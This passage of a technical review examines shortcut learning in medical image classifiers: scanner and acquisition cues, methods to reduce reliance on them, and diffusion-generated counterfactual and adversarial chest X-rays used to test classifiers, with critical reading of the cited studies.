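In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) compared cues spread over the whole image with cues in one place. They trained networks on 2,914 chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, after adding either random noise or a small square to images of one group. In the test images, the cue was equally common in diseased and healthy patients. They measured the difference in sensitivity between diseased patients whose images followed the training pattern and those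 whose images broke it.

When the noise matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, the network detected every diseased patient who fitted the pattern and none of the others, a difference of 1.00. The difference fell to 0.94, 0.75 and 0.45 as the link weakened to 95%, 85% and 75%. A network trained without noise still had a difference of 0.13, because noise disturbed its scores too.

The noise also kept the network from learning to recognize the disease. On X-rays without a planted cue, the network trained with perfectly matched noise had an AUROC of 0.49. A network trained with a square that changed position scored 0.70, close to the 0.75 of a network trained on unaltered images. The noise was probably so easy to detect that learning other features would have barely reduced the training error.

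The same experiment on photographs of skin lesions shows why a baseline without the cue is necessary. The network trained without noise had a difference in sensitivity of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a network trained with noise that had a 75% link to the diagnosis. The larger difference came from unfamiliar noise, but a tester who looked only at the first network might have blamed a shortcut that it could not have learned.

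Juodelyte and colleagues tested whether a network's earlier training affects its reliance on planted cues. Developers usually start from a network already trained on something else, most often ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. RadImageNet is a medical alternative of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The team trained networks from each starting point to find lung masses, adding a cue to some or all of the diseased images. The cues were a small tag, slight smoothing, and the kind of noise a lower radiation dose produces. The smoothing and the noise were too faint to see.

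Networks pretrained on ImageNet and RadImageNet scored about the same when the test images followed the same pattern as the training images. The team then reversed the pattern, putting the cue on every healthy image. As they strengthened the link between smoothing and disease in the CT training set from zero to perfect, the AUROC on this reversed test fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for the ImageNet networks, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for the RadImageNet networks. When the cue was the tag, a perfect link in training gave AUROCs of 0.02 for ImageNet and 0.22 for RadImageNet.

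On X-rays, both kinds of network relied heavily on the noise. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest this is because RadImageNet contains no X-rays, so its networks had not learned to ignore noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. The X-ray training set had only 248 images, and the RadImageNet networks trained for about twice as long, which could account for some of the differences elsewhere. Even so, two networks with the same ordinary test score can depend on a cue to very different degrees, and a developer would have to reverse the cue to find out.

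### Real machines as the cue

Artificial noise and squares are cruder than the differences between real machines. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, used real machines and controlled only which patients went with which machine. In photoacoustic imaging, tissue absorbs pulses of laser light and gives off ultrasound, which a computer turns into a picture of, for example, the oxygen in the blood.

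The team examined four machines of the same model, each of which left its own traces in the images. One machine had four broken sensors, which caused streaks, and it also added faint rings of noise. On another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The team corrected these faults in several steps, which reduced a measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine from 0.440 to 0.189 (0 means no dependence). The same measure for disease fell only from 0.045 to 0.043, so the correction seems to have preserved the signs of disease.

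A network could still identify the machine from the corrected images with an AUROC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. Corrections that look adequate to a person can therefore leave a cue intact.

Bender and colleagues next trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries, using calf images from two of the machines. The full dataset covered 295 people, and each machine had imaged about half of the patients and half of the healthy volunteers. The team selected training images so that machine and disease were correlated to different degrees. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people were imaged on one machine, and the rest on the other.

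At that strength, the classifier's specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines, and its sensitivity differed by 31. Its AUROC was good on test sets with the same link and fell steadily as the team weakened and then reversed the link. A classifier trained without a link had a stable AUROC, and its specificity and sensitivity differed by only 7 and 13 points between the machines. This comes close to the ideal experiment, because the machines stayed the same while the instability appeared and disappeared with the link in the training data.

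The test groups were small, though. The 95% confidence interval for the 13-point difference ran from −19 to 44 points, so the balanced classifier could still have favoured one machine considerably. The two machines were also different versions of the same model, and two machines of the same version might differ less.

Some bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, where 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other would be imaged on the same machine. A hospital could easily reach that level by accident. Bender and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the machine being much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was only about 0.77. They also warn that images from a single machine can contain a cue, because its sensors age and its software changes. If a study images healthy volunteers first and patients later, the network could learn to separate the two groups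 by when they were imaged rather than by signs of disease.

### Measuring how much a trained network uses the cue

In most hospital datasets, researchers cannot change which patients were scanned on which machine. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead estimated what a trained network would have done without a given piece of information. They trained the network to recognise Parkinson's disease from brain MRI scans of 835 people at nine sites. A second model, which represented the causes of the network's internal values, then estimated what those values would have been without the effect of the site. The team changed the values just before the network's final step and did not alter the images.

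Removing the site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, so more than a third of the network's apparent skill above chance (0.5) depended on the site. As a control, removing the patient's sex changed the AUROC by only 0.004, which shows that the procedure does not damage every prediction. A linear probe could not have shown that the network relied on the site, because a network can encode a cue without using it.

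The 0.09 may still be too high an estimate of the scanners' effect. If some sites had patients with more advanced disease, removing everything related to the site would also remove real signs of Parkinson's. The estimate also depends on how well the second model captures the site's effect, which nobody can check directly on real patients.

### Changing the training images

The simplest way to remove a cue is to vary it at random during training. Acquisition augmentation does this by randomly changing the noise, contrast or sharpness of training images regardless of the diagnosis, which weakens any link between the cue and the disease. It also exposes the network to more kinds of image.

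Augmentation often weakens the link in one direction only. In the earlier invented example, staff used a bedside scanner for 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. Suppose the bedside images are grainier, and a developer adds matching grain to a random half of the fixed-scanner images.

- A grainy image now comes from 90% of the diseased patients and 60% of the healthy ones, so grain favours disease by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 before.
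- A clean image comes from 10% of the diseased patients and 40% of the healthy ones, so it still counts 4 to 1 against disease.

To remove the cue completely, the developer would have to add grain to every image from the fixed scanner. The grain would hide that scanner's finest detail, which might include hairline scars.

General-purpose augmentation can also miss the cue. Boland and colleagues tried several common kinds on their chest X-rays, and the table shows the difference in sensitivity, as defined above, when the link between cue and disease was 95%.

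| Training method | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in changing places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Small rotations and flips | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Blanking out a random area | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Blending pairs of images | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Pasting in part of another image | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Guidance from a teacher network | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

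Pasting part of one image into another worked fairly well against small squares because it often covers or moves them. Noise survived because it is present in every part of the image. None of these methods varied the noise itself, but an experiment by Juodelyte and colleagues suggests that doing so would help. Their networks relied on noise less when it was added to the X-rays of both groups, in different amounts, than when it was added to only one group.

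The teacher method in the last row needs a small set of images without the cue. Boland and colleagues trained one network, the teacher, on a clean fifth of their data. They then trained a second network on the remaining images, which contained the cue, and penalised it when the predictions from its inner layers differed from the teacher's. With perfectly matched noise, this raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.73 on X-rays from another hospital, compared with 0.74 for a network trained only on clean images. Matching only the final predictions worked much less well.

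This approach requires images known to lack the cue, which may not exist in a hospital where every scanner leaves traces. With a weaker link of 75%, the benefit on chest X-rays depended on the cue. The difference in sensitivity fell from 0.39 to 0.13 for the fixed square and from 0.20 to 0.06 for the moving square, but only from 0.45 to 0.36 for noise.

Rebalancing changes how often each image appears in training, but not the images themselves. A developer can discard images until every scanner has the same share of diseased patients. Suppose the bedside example has 1,000 images of diseased people and 1,000 of healthy people. The two rare groups have 200 images each, so balancing leaves 800 of the 2,000 images. With a split of 95% and 5%, it leaves only 200. Bender and colleagues balanced their data this way and note that a smaller training set can make predictions less reliable. Repeating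 the rare images avoids discarding any, but in the 95% case each rare image has to appear 19 times as often as each common one, and the network may memorise the rare images.

### Separating the cue from the disease inside the network

Other methods change what information the network encodes about each image. Müller and Berens compared several of these methods on their retinal scans, where a filter that removed a band of fine detail was paired with drusen in 95% of the training images.

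In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to detect the filter from the network's internal numbers, and the network is rewarded for making it fail. The loss is

L = L(disease) − λ · L(cue),

where each term is a cross-entropy and λ sets how much the cue matters. In latent splitting, the network produces two sets of numbers, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the cue, and the loss is

L = ½ · [L(disease) + L(cue)] + λ · D(*z*₁, *z*₂),

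where D measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other. One choice for D is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Another is mutual information, which a further network has to estimate.

The table gives the AUROC for drusen when the filter was unrelated to the diagnosis and when the team reversed the link between them. The fourth column shows how often a simple classifier could detect the filter from the numbers meant to represent the disease; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

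| Method | AUROC, no link | AUROC, reversed link | Filter detected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.92 | 0.74 | 84% | 5 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.90 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.97 | 0.93 | 76% | 11 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.95 | 0.88 | 77% | 11 minutes |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.99 | 0.98 | 55% | 10 minutes |
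| Mutual information | 0.97 | 0.97 | 53% | 76 minutes |

None of these methods reduced the AUROC on unfiltered scans by more than 0.01. Rebalancing made the network much more stable, but the filter could still be identified from the network's internal activations in 80% of cases. This is another sign that a network can encode a cue without relying on it heavily. The remaining information could matter if a developer later built a different classifier on the same network.

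In a second test, the task was to find fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, and the cue was the patient's sex. When the link between sex and fluid was reversed, the AUROC was 0.46 with ordinary training, 0.49 with distance correlation and 0.64 with adversarial training. Rebalancing gave 0.84, and combining it with distance correlation gave 0.85.

This may be because hiding the cue conflicts with recognising the disease. If 95% of the diseased patients share a cue, a network that recognises the disease perfectly also predicts the cue correctly 95% of the time. Hiding the cue then means losing some of what the network has learned about the disease. Rebalancing first removes the correlation between the cue and the disease, which resolves the conflict. Veitch and colleagues avoided the same conflict in their text experiments by applying the penalty separately to each label.

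These methods need a label for the cue on every training image, and Müller and Berens tested only one cue at a time. They point out that a network may switch to another shortcut once the first is removed. On the retinal scans, the methods clearly helped only when the link was at least 90%, but on the chest X-rays several already helped at 70%.

### Calibrating each group separately

Another approach leaves the network alone and corrects its scores. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the fact that ordinary training makes a network's average score in each group match how common the disease was there. If most training patients with a chest drain had a collapsed lung, everyone with a drain gets a high score. The remedy is to calibrate each group as if the disease were equally common in all of them. If the scores are already calibrated within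 a group, the corrected odds are

*r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − π) / π,

where *r* is the original score and π is the share of diseased people in that group's training data.

In the bedside example, the patient with the faint shadow scored 0.89 on the bedside scanner and 0.33 on the fixed one, or odds of 8 and 0.5. The disease was present in 80% of the bedside training images and 20% of the others, so the correction divides the bedside odds by 4 and multiplies the fixed-scanner odds by 4. Both become 2, which is a probability of 0.67 based on the shadow alone.

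Kina and Petersen tested a version that fits a correction curve to each group's validation images. They used chest drains, which are not part of acquisition, but the calculation is the same for scanners. The AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on patients who broke the training pattern (diseased people without a drain and healthy people with one). It fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on patients who fitted the pattern. The network had therefore learned real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drain had outweighed them in its predictions.

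The method lowers performance on patients who fitted the pattern. That is acceptable if the original 0.995 came mostly from drains, but a hospital where the pattern always held would get the drop with no benefit. The test set had just 100 images, and another network supplied the drain labels. On two large ready-made networks, the corrected scores gave a better ranking among patients who broke the pattern than among those who fitted it, for example 0.87 against 0.76. Either the correction went too far or the patients who broke the pattern were easier to classify.

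Using the method also requires knowing each new patient's group. A person or another network must check the image for a drain, whereas the image header usually names the scanner. Kheiron's separate thresholds for each software version in Aberdeen were a simpler correction of this kind. Neither those thresholds nor group calibration can help if the scanner makes the disease harder to see.

### Robust pathology models

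Developers increasingly build classifiers for tissue slides on foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled images. A foundation model turns each piece of a slide into a list of numbers, and a small classifier then uses the list to make a specific diagnosis. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the hospital an image came from can be predicted from these lists with high accuracy. A classifier built on them could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut.

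*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) further trains a model on images of matching tissue spots, taken with several scanners and stains. The training brings the lists of numbers the model produces for the same spot closer together. This requires no diagnoses and changes only a small number of added parameters, but laboratories must stain and scan the same tissue several times.

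Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, further trained ten existing models to make them less sensitive to differences in staining and scanners. Their main measure, an index of whether images with similar embeddings share a tissue type rather than a hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on average.

The change is clearest in Phikon-v2. The team automatically grouped the model's lists for lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals, none of which had contributed to the extra training. Before that training, the groups corresponded to the hospital and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. The three hospitals that used the same scanner model fell into a single group, which suggests that the scanner mattered more than other differences between them. After the training, the groups corresponded to whether the tissue contained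 cancer and had almost no relation to the hospital.

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv report no trade-off with performance, which is true of most of the averages. The mean correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on slide-level tasks such as tumour grading rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Some results got worse, however. For melanoma, one model's correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.647, and another model ranked lower overall on a set of tests of classifying small pieces of tissue.

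Few studies confirm such gains independently. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images. Only 24.5% tested their results on outside data, and ten reported on calibration or uncertainty. A uniform shift in scores like the one that may have occurred in Aberdeen could go unnoticed in nearly all of them.

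### When more invariance does harm

In the pathology results, stability and average performance rose together, which can happen when the information removed was mostly noise for the task. More invariance can reduce performance when acquisition carries information about the patient. At the nine sites in the Parkinson's study, removing the site's influence lowered AUROC by 0.09, and a hospital whose patients and scanners stayed the same would see the same drop.

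That loss is worth accepting if the information only reflects one site having recruited more patients with Parkinson's, since this is useless to a doctor examining a person at that site. But if the information reflects more severe disease at the site, removing it would discard real evidence. Neither an invariance penalty nor a balanced dataset can show which case applies.

Removing a cue also protects a model only against variation present in its training data. The results from the five Dutch hospitals are somewhat reassuring because the models coped with hospitals they had not seen, though a new hospital may well use a familiar model of scanner. A software update can produce images of a kind that no hospital had before. If Kheiron had balanced cancers across all five Aberdeen machines before the update, no machine could have served as a cue for cancer, but none of the training images would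 have shown how version 1.8 of the software changed mammograms.

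## Generated images that change the classifier but not the clinician

Some changes in acquisition are too complicated to write as a formula. Suppose a developer wants to know how a bedside AP radiograph would have looked if the patient had stood for a PA view. The heart should be narrower, the shoulder blades should move off the lungs, and any fluid around the lung should sink to the base of the chest. A physical simulation would need a three-dimensional model of the patient, which can't be recovered from one flat image. An image generator, a network trained to produce images like those in a large collection, can make these changes together because it has learned from many examples which ones occur together. Its output is partly a guess, because where a shoulder blade hid the lung, the generator fills in lung typical of other patients.

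Some researchers use a computer to search for any version of a patient's image that changes the prediction. Others change one specific factor, such as the view or the scanner, and try to keep everything else the same.

### How a diffusion model rebuilds an X-ray

Many of these tests use a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. Subtracting the predicted noise cleans up the image. Repeating this over many steps, starting from pure noise, produces a new image. The network can also take a written description as input, which steers the result.

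Popular models such as Stable Diffusion save computation by working on a compressed image. They use an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder network turns the grid back into a picture.

Researchers can rebuild an existing X-ray by adding only some noise and then removing it. If *z*₀ is the compressed X-ray and ε is the noise, the noisy version is

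*z* = √α · *z*₀ + √(1 − α) · ε,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The network estimates the noise as ε̂, and subtracting this estimate gives

*ẑ*₀ = [*z* − √(1 − α) · ε̂] / √α = *z*₀ + √((1 − α) / α) · (ε − ε̂).

A perfect estimate ε̂ would return the compressed X-ray unchanged. Each error in the estimate alters the picture by a third of the error's size when α is 0.9 and by its full size when α is 0.5. The description affects the result only through ε̂, so a different description produces different errors.

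### Searching for an X-ray that changes the prediction

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan et al., 2026) uses these errors to attack chest X-ray classifiers. The attack searches over text inputs only and keeps the generator and classifier fixed.

1. Insert a made-up word into the phrase "chest X-ray image of … pathology". A text encoder, another network, turns the phrase into numbers.
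2. Rebuild the patient's X-ray with the generator, using those numbers as the description.
3. Score the rebuilt X-ray with the classifier.
4. Adjust the text encoder so that the score moves towards the wrong answer, and repeat.
5. Among the versions that fool the classifier, keep the one whose pixels differ least from the original.

The team tested three network designs on two tasks: detecting atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, and predicting 15 labels at once. In the second task, the search aimed to make the classifier miss every disease the patient had. For comparison, the team ran three attacks that alter pixels directly. FGSM takes a single step in the most damaging direction, PGD takes many small steps, and Carlini–Wagner looks for a small change that still fools the classifier. The table gives the AUROCs.

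| Task and network | Original images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Generator search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| 15 labels, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| 15 labels, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
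| 15 labels, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

An AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the atelectasis search lowers diseased patients' scores and raises healthy patients' scores. In three example X-rays labelled "no finding", the search made the classifier report consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart.

The generated images also stayed closer to the originals. Their SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images, averaged 0.91, compared with 0.85 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.52 for FGSM. Their LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features, averaged 0.17, compared with 0.24 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.81 for FGSM.

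Pal and colleagues' comparison with pixel attacks is weaker than it looks, because they did not compare the attacks at equal distances from the original image and may have run the pixel attacks at less than full strength. Their PGD attack left visible patterns but lowered ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis by only 0.011. Mouton and colleagues, by contrast, altered networks' diagnoses with pixel changes a specialist would not notice.

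The team also tried several defences on the 15-label EfficientNet. Smoothing the images raised its AUROC under the generator search from 0.444 to 0.458. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set, raised it to 0.494 when half the training images were attacked and to 0.536 when three quarters were. The increase to 0.536 recovered about a quarter of the AUROC lost under the search.

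The smoothing filter was probably too weak to show whether the search relied on broad patterns or fine texture. It helped as little against FGSM, which covers the image in fine noise, as it did against the search.

### What the clinician's agreement can establish

If an attack adds a tumour to an image of the lung, the classifier's prediction should change. Pal and colleagues therefore checked whether the clinical reading stayed the same, and report that it did for 95.9% of the atelectasis images and 73.8% of the 15-label images. They infer that the classifiers may depend on features that clinicians do not use.

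Requiring clinician agreement is sensible, but the review was preliminary and apparently involved only one clinician. The paper does not report how many images the clinician read or whether they knew which ones were altered. The 73.8% figure appears only in the abstract. The paper also does not report how often the same clinician changes a reading when shown the same X-ray twice, so the 4.1% of atelectasis readings that changed could be ordinary inconsistency.

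About a quarter of readings changed in the 15-label task, and this larger share could simply reflect the number of labels. If each of 15 findings independently has a 2% chance of changing, the whole reading stays the same in 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of cases. The generator could also have added or removed visible disease in many images, in which case the classifier was right to change its output.

The most important measure is how often the classifier's output changed while the clinician's reading of the same image did not. Suppose the search changes the classifier's output in 50 of 100 images, and the clinician's reading changes in 26. Among the 50 images that changed the classifier's output, the reading could have stayed the same in as few as 24, if all 26 are among them, or in all 50, if none are. Pal and colleagues report the two results separately, so the overlap is unknown. The AUROCs must also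 include failed attacks, because if every atelectasis prediction were wrong, all the healthy patients would score above all the diseased ones and the AUROC would be 0. The paper gives no success rate.

A clinician may give the same reading even when the generator has changed the disease. If the generator shrinks a moderate effusion to a small one, the clinician still writes "effusion", while the classifier's score may drop below its threshold in response to the change in pathology. Asking clinicians to grade the amount of disease, instead of only naming it, would catch many such cases.

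*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a more thorough reader study of a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited images without knowing which disease had been requested. They found 93% of the images realistic, and six of the eight diseases appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. However, for most of the diseases other than an enlarged heart, 35% to 50% of the images also showed an enlarged heart.

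That side effect matters because the team then used the tool to look for shortcuts. Adding one disease raised four classifiers' scores for others, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as shortcut learning. But where the edit had also enlarged the heart, a higher score for an enlarged heart was correct. The readers noticed this problem, which a similarity score alone would not have revealed. The study included no real images for comparison, so nobody knows what share of ordinary X-rays these readers would have called unrealistic. Cooke and colleagues also warn that edits may leave changes no reader can see. This is a practical concern because RoentMod uses RoentGen, whose images a network could tell from real ones by contrast.

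### The generator's own signature

Pal and colleagues report no control in which X-rays pass through the generator without the search. The generator's compression and noise removal alter an image even without an attempt to fool the classifier, so they could account for some of the lost AUROC.

Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, ran this control on 520 crops of breast lesions from CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms. They reconstructed the crops and ran the same fixed classifiers on the original and reconstructed versions. The table shows the results for classifying lesions as benign or malignant.

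| Method of rebuilding | LPIPS distance from original | Change in AUROC | Calls that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with continuous values | 0.029 | +0.004 | 11% |
| Autoencoder with a fixed set of codes | 0.062 | −0.001 | 14% |
| Diffusion | 0.584 | −0.253 | 40% |

The autoencoders barely changed the AUROC but changed more than one in ten of the classifier's calls, mostly in borderline cases. Without this control, a tester who counted changed calls after an edit could attribute all of them to the edit. The autoencoders' true effect may be larger, because every generator received the correct label for the lesion and could have used it to restore signs of cancer or benign disease.

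For masses, diffusion alone lowered the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.461. Bertrand and Cardei say that the classifier was systematically misled, but the confidence interval for the drop is wide enough to include an AUROC of 0.5, so the images may have lost the information the classifier needed. Damage from rebuilding the images could also explain the results of the attack on chest X-rays, where the AUROCs for 15 labels were between 0.44 and 0.49. It is a less likely explanation for DenseNet's 0.389 on atelectasis, because lost information alone should not reverse the ranking.

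It is uncertain how much damage to expect. The LPIPS distance in the chest X-ray attack was 0.167, which falls between the values for the autoencoders and the diffusion model in the table, although distances from different studies are only roughly comparable. When Bertrand and Cardei increased the amount of noise, the loss of AUROC grew steadily from almost nothing to 0.292. A good generator may therefore do little harm when little noise is added. *PRISM* (2025), which describes another diffusion editor for medical images, reports that rebuilding images without an edit hardly changed a classifier's outputs. This result does not apply directly to the method of Pal and colleagues, who add random noise and remove it in one step, because the *PRISM* editor first works out how to reproduce the particular image. The *PRISM* editor also struggled with small lettering, which some classifiers use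 as a shortcut.

A generator trained at one hospital can distort images from another. Xing and colleagues trained theirs on CheXpert, from Stanford, and adapted it to ChestX-ray14, from the National Institutes of Health. When they left the autoencoder unchanged, rebuilding an X-ray with no requested change produced large errors around the lungs. Adapting the autoencoder as well cut the LPIPS distance from 0.092 to 0.015. Pal and colleagues describe their generator as a pretrained Stable Diffusion model and mention no further training on X-rays. If it had none, its changes may reflect everyday pictures more than the ways radiographs vary.

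The signature an autoencoder leaves in an image is a particular problem for studies of texture. *Order within Chaos* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, argues mathematically that an autoencoder weakens sensor noise if it acts like a smoothing filter on small disturbances. *DinoLizer* (2025) uses separate classes for untouched parts of a picture and parts that an editor only compressed and rebuilt, because the rebuilt parts carry traces of the autoencoder. Passing an X-ray through a generator that uses an autoencoder could therefore replace the detector's grain with the generator's. A classifier that relied on grain might then fail without any search for changes that fool it, but so might one that relied on hairline scars.

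### Worst cases and unnamed changes

The search shows that a damaging image exists, but it does not measure how often a hospital would encounter one. Even if only one in a million plausible versions of an X-ray changed the prediction, a good search might find it. Pal and colleagues could estimate a rate by generating, say, 100 versions of each X-ray with randomly chosen ordinary descriptions and counting how many change the classifier's output. That rate would apply only to the generator's images, which might not match those from any hospital.

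The images found by the search may not be plausible. Pal and colleagues argue that the generator keeps them close to real radiographs, but the search can produce text inputs unlike any in its training data, and the generator is not guaranteed to turn those into realistic images. High similarity to the original image shows only that the change was small, as it is in many pixel attacks.

The change is also not tied to a named acquisition setting. It could be a shift in contrast, a loss of grain, a slightly wider heart or a mixture that no scanner produces. The paper suggests that such attacks can reveal reliance on texture, acquisition signals or other non-causal features, but the experiment does not distinguish these from one another or from faint signs of disease.

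A radiologist could compare the cardiothoracic ratio before and after the change in the existing X-ray that the classifier newly labelled as showing an enlarged heart. If the ratio was the same, heart width could not explain the new label. Testing the images on separately trained classifiers would also help, since a change that affects only one network's label is more likely to depend on a quirk of that network than on a cue common to the training data. Pal and colleagues leave this test to future work.

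### Editing one named factor

Editing a specific feature of an image can avoid much of this ambiguity. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) removed the disease from chest X-rays and kept the marks left by image acquisition. This edit should change a classifier's prediction if the classifier relied on the disease, but not if it relied on those marks.

In one study, researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on positive images from Valencia and negative images from Boston, so an image's source was enough to predict its diagnosis. They then edited the Valencian images with a prompt describing a normal X-ray, but only inside boxes drawn around the signs of COVID-19. This left 2,774 images that should have counted as negative but still had the Valencian markers and framing.

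| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy on real images from both sources | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Valencian positives, Boston negatives | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| Valencian positives and negatives | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The first classifier still classified about 94% of the edited images as positive, while the second classified most of the same images as negative. The second classifier serves as a control, because both should have performed poorly if the editing had left obvious disease or ruined the images.

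However, the control does not rule out that a trace of the generator made images look less like Boston ones to the first classifier, which had learned to separate Boston images from Valencian ones. Passing Boston images through the generator unedited would show whether this happened. The simpler explanation is that the classifier had labelled these images by their source all along, and the source was still detectable after the edit. The test does not show which mark of the source the classifier used.

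The boxes were necessary because generators learn misleading correlations too. When the team used an earlier method without them, removing COVID-19 from an image also altered the left-right markers and reduced the contrast. Removing a collapsed lung also removed the chest drain. A classifier that relied on the drain would then have given the right answer because the drain was gone, and the test would not have revealed the shortcut.

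RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The text prompt acts only inside an "edit" mask, and after every step the program restores the contents of a "keep" mask. The area outside both can adjust slightly, which avoids a visible seam. With the drain in the keep mask, RadEdit produced 628 images showing a drain but no collapsed lung, whereas the real test set had only 16 such cases. A collapsed-lung classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% on real images to 17.9% on the edited ones. The accuracy of a second classifier, which had also learned to outline the collapsed lung and the drain, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%.

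A change of view affects the whole image, so masks cannot handle it. Xing and colleagues instead record each X-ray's view and the patient's sex, age and effusion status. Their generator uses these values to convert the image into noise, then converts the noise back with one value changed. The noise is meant to hold everything else about the patient.

Their effusion classifiers, described earlier, changed more predictions when view and effusion were more strongly linked in training. On the generated other-view images, AUROC fell from 0.75 at the weakest link to 0.53 at the strongest, while on real images it fell from 0.84 to 0.70. As a control, the team flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or varied their brightness. The share of predictions that these edits changed stayed flat as the link grew stronger, so the classifiers had not become more sensitive to image changes in general.

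That control does not measure the generator's signature. The team rebuilt images without changing the view, but reported only how similar the pictures were, not how many predictions changed. They also used other classifiers to check the edits. By that measure, 99.6% of the view changes succeeded, but a separate effusion classifier matched the patient's original status in only 72.6% of images after a view change, compared with 82.7% after an age change. The view change may have damaged signs of fluid in some images, or the effusion classifier may have made mistakes. Having radiologists read the edited images could have helped to tell which.

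Adding view-swapped copies to the training set made the classifiers more stable. According to the paper's appendix, one version of the generator made these copies and another made the test images, but the main text names the same version for both. Using two versions would make the improvement more convincing, although both appear to come from the same pretrained model and may leave the same signature in their images.

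Xing and colleagues also edited "devices" in images from a Brazilian collection. These were support devices on the patient, such as tubes, not X-ray machines. Another classifier, used to check the edits, classed 73% of them as successful.

### Comparing generated changes with real ones

The best check on a generated scanner change is whether it predicts how a classifier performs on images from the real scanner. Stammel and colleagues did this check with the pneumonia classifiers they had trained on images from one make of scanner. Their generator, which received no diagnoses, redrew each test image as if it came from the other make. They then compared the change in average precision on the generated images with the change on real images from that make.

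The two changes had a correlation of 0.93 across 18 results, compared with 0.30 for adjusting sharpness, the best of the simple alterations. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC ones, as predicted from the generated images.

The generated images were less useful for choosing between classifiers. The 18 results came from nine classifiers trained on each of the two scanner makes. A test that predicted only the fall in one group and the rise in the other would correctly order every pair of results from different groups, which is 81 of the 153 possible pairs. If the order within each group were random, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) would be about 81/153, or 0.53. The measured value was 0.49, so the high correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two scanner changes.

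On mammograms, where the classifiers graded breast density, the generated images gave the right direction in 96% of comparisons but underestimated some drops in performance. The average error in AUROC was 0.003 for the Clearview CSm scanner but 0.031 for the Senograph 2000D, hardly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 for simple changes in brightness, contrast or sharpness.

The generator had trained on images from every scanner it imitated, so it could not have predicted the effect of the Aberdeen software update. It might have helped soon afterwards, once unlabelled images from the new version were available. The team has not yet asked radiologists to review the generated images. Matching average performance also doesn't prove that each patient's image is right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

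### A test that could settle the matter

A study could combine the strengths of these designs by testing one named factor, such as an update to a scanner's processing software.

1. Train a generator on images from both software versions, labelled by version but not by diagnosis.
2. Rebuild each patient's image twice, once with the recorded version and once with the other, using the same random noise. Compare the classifier's scores on these two images. Both carry the generator's signature, so most of the difference should come from the named factor. Repeating the process with new noise shows how much the scores vary by chance.
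3. Mix original, rebuilt and edited images and give them to several radiologists who don't know which is which. Each radiologist should see only one version of most patients' images, grade how much disease is visible, and read some images twice to show how consistent the grades are.
4. Confirm the result on real images by reprocessing raw exposures, as suggested earlier for software updates. The classifier's scores should move in the same direction and by a similar amount as they did on the generated images.

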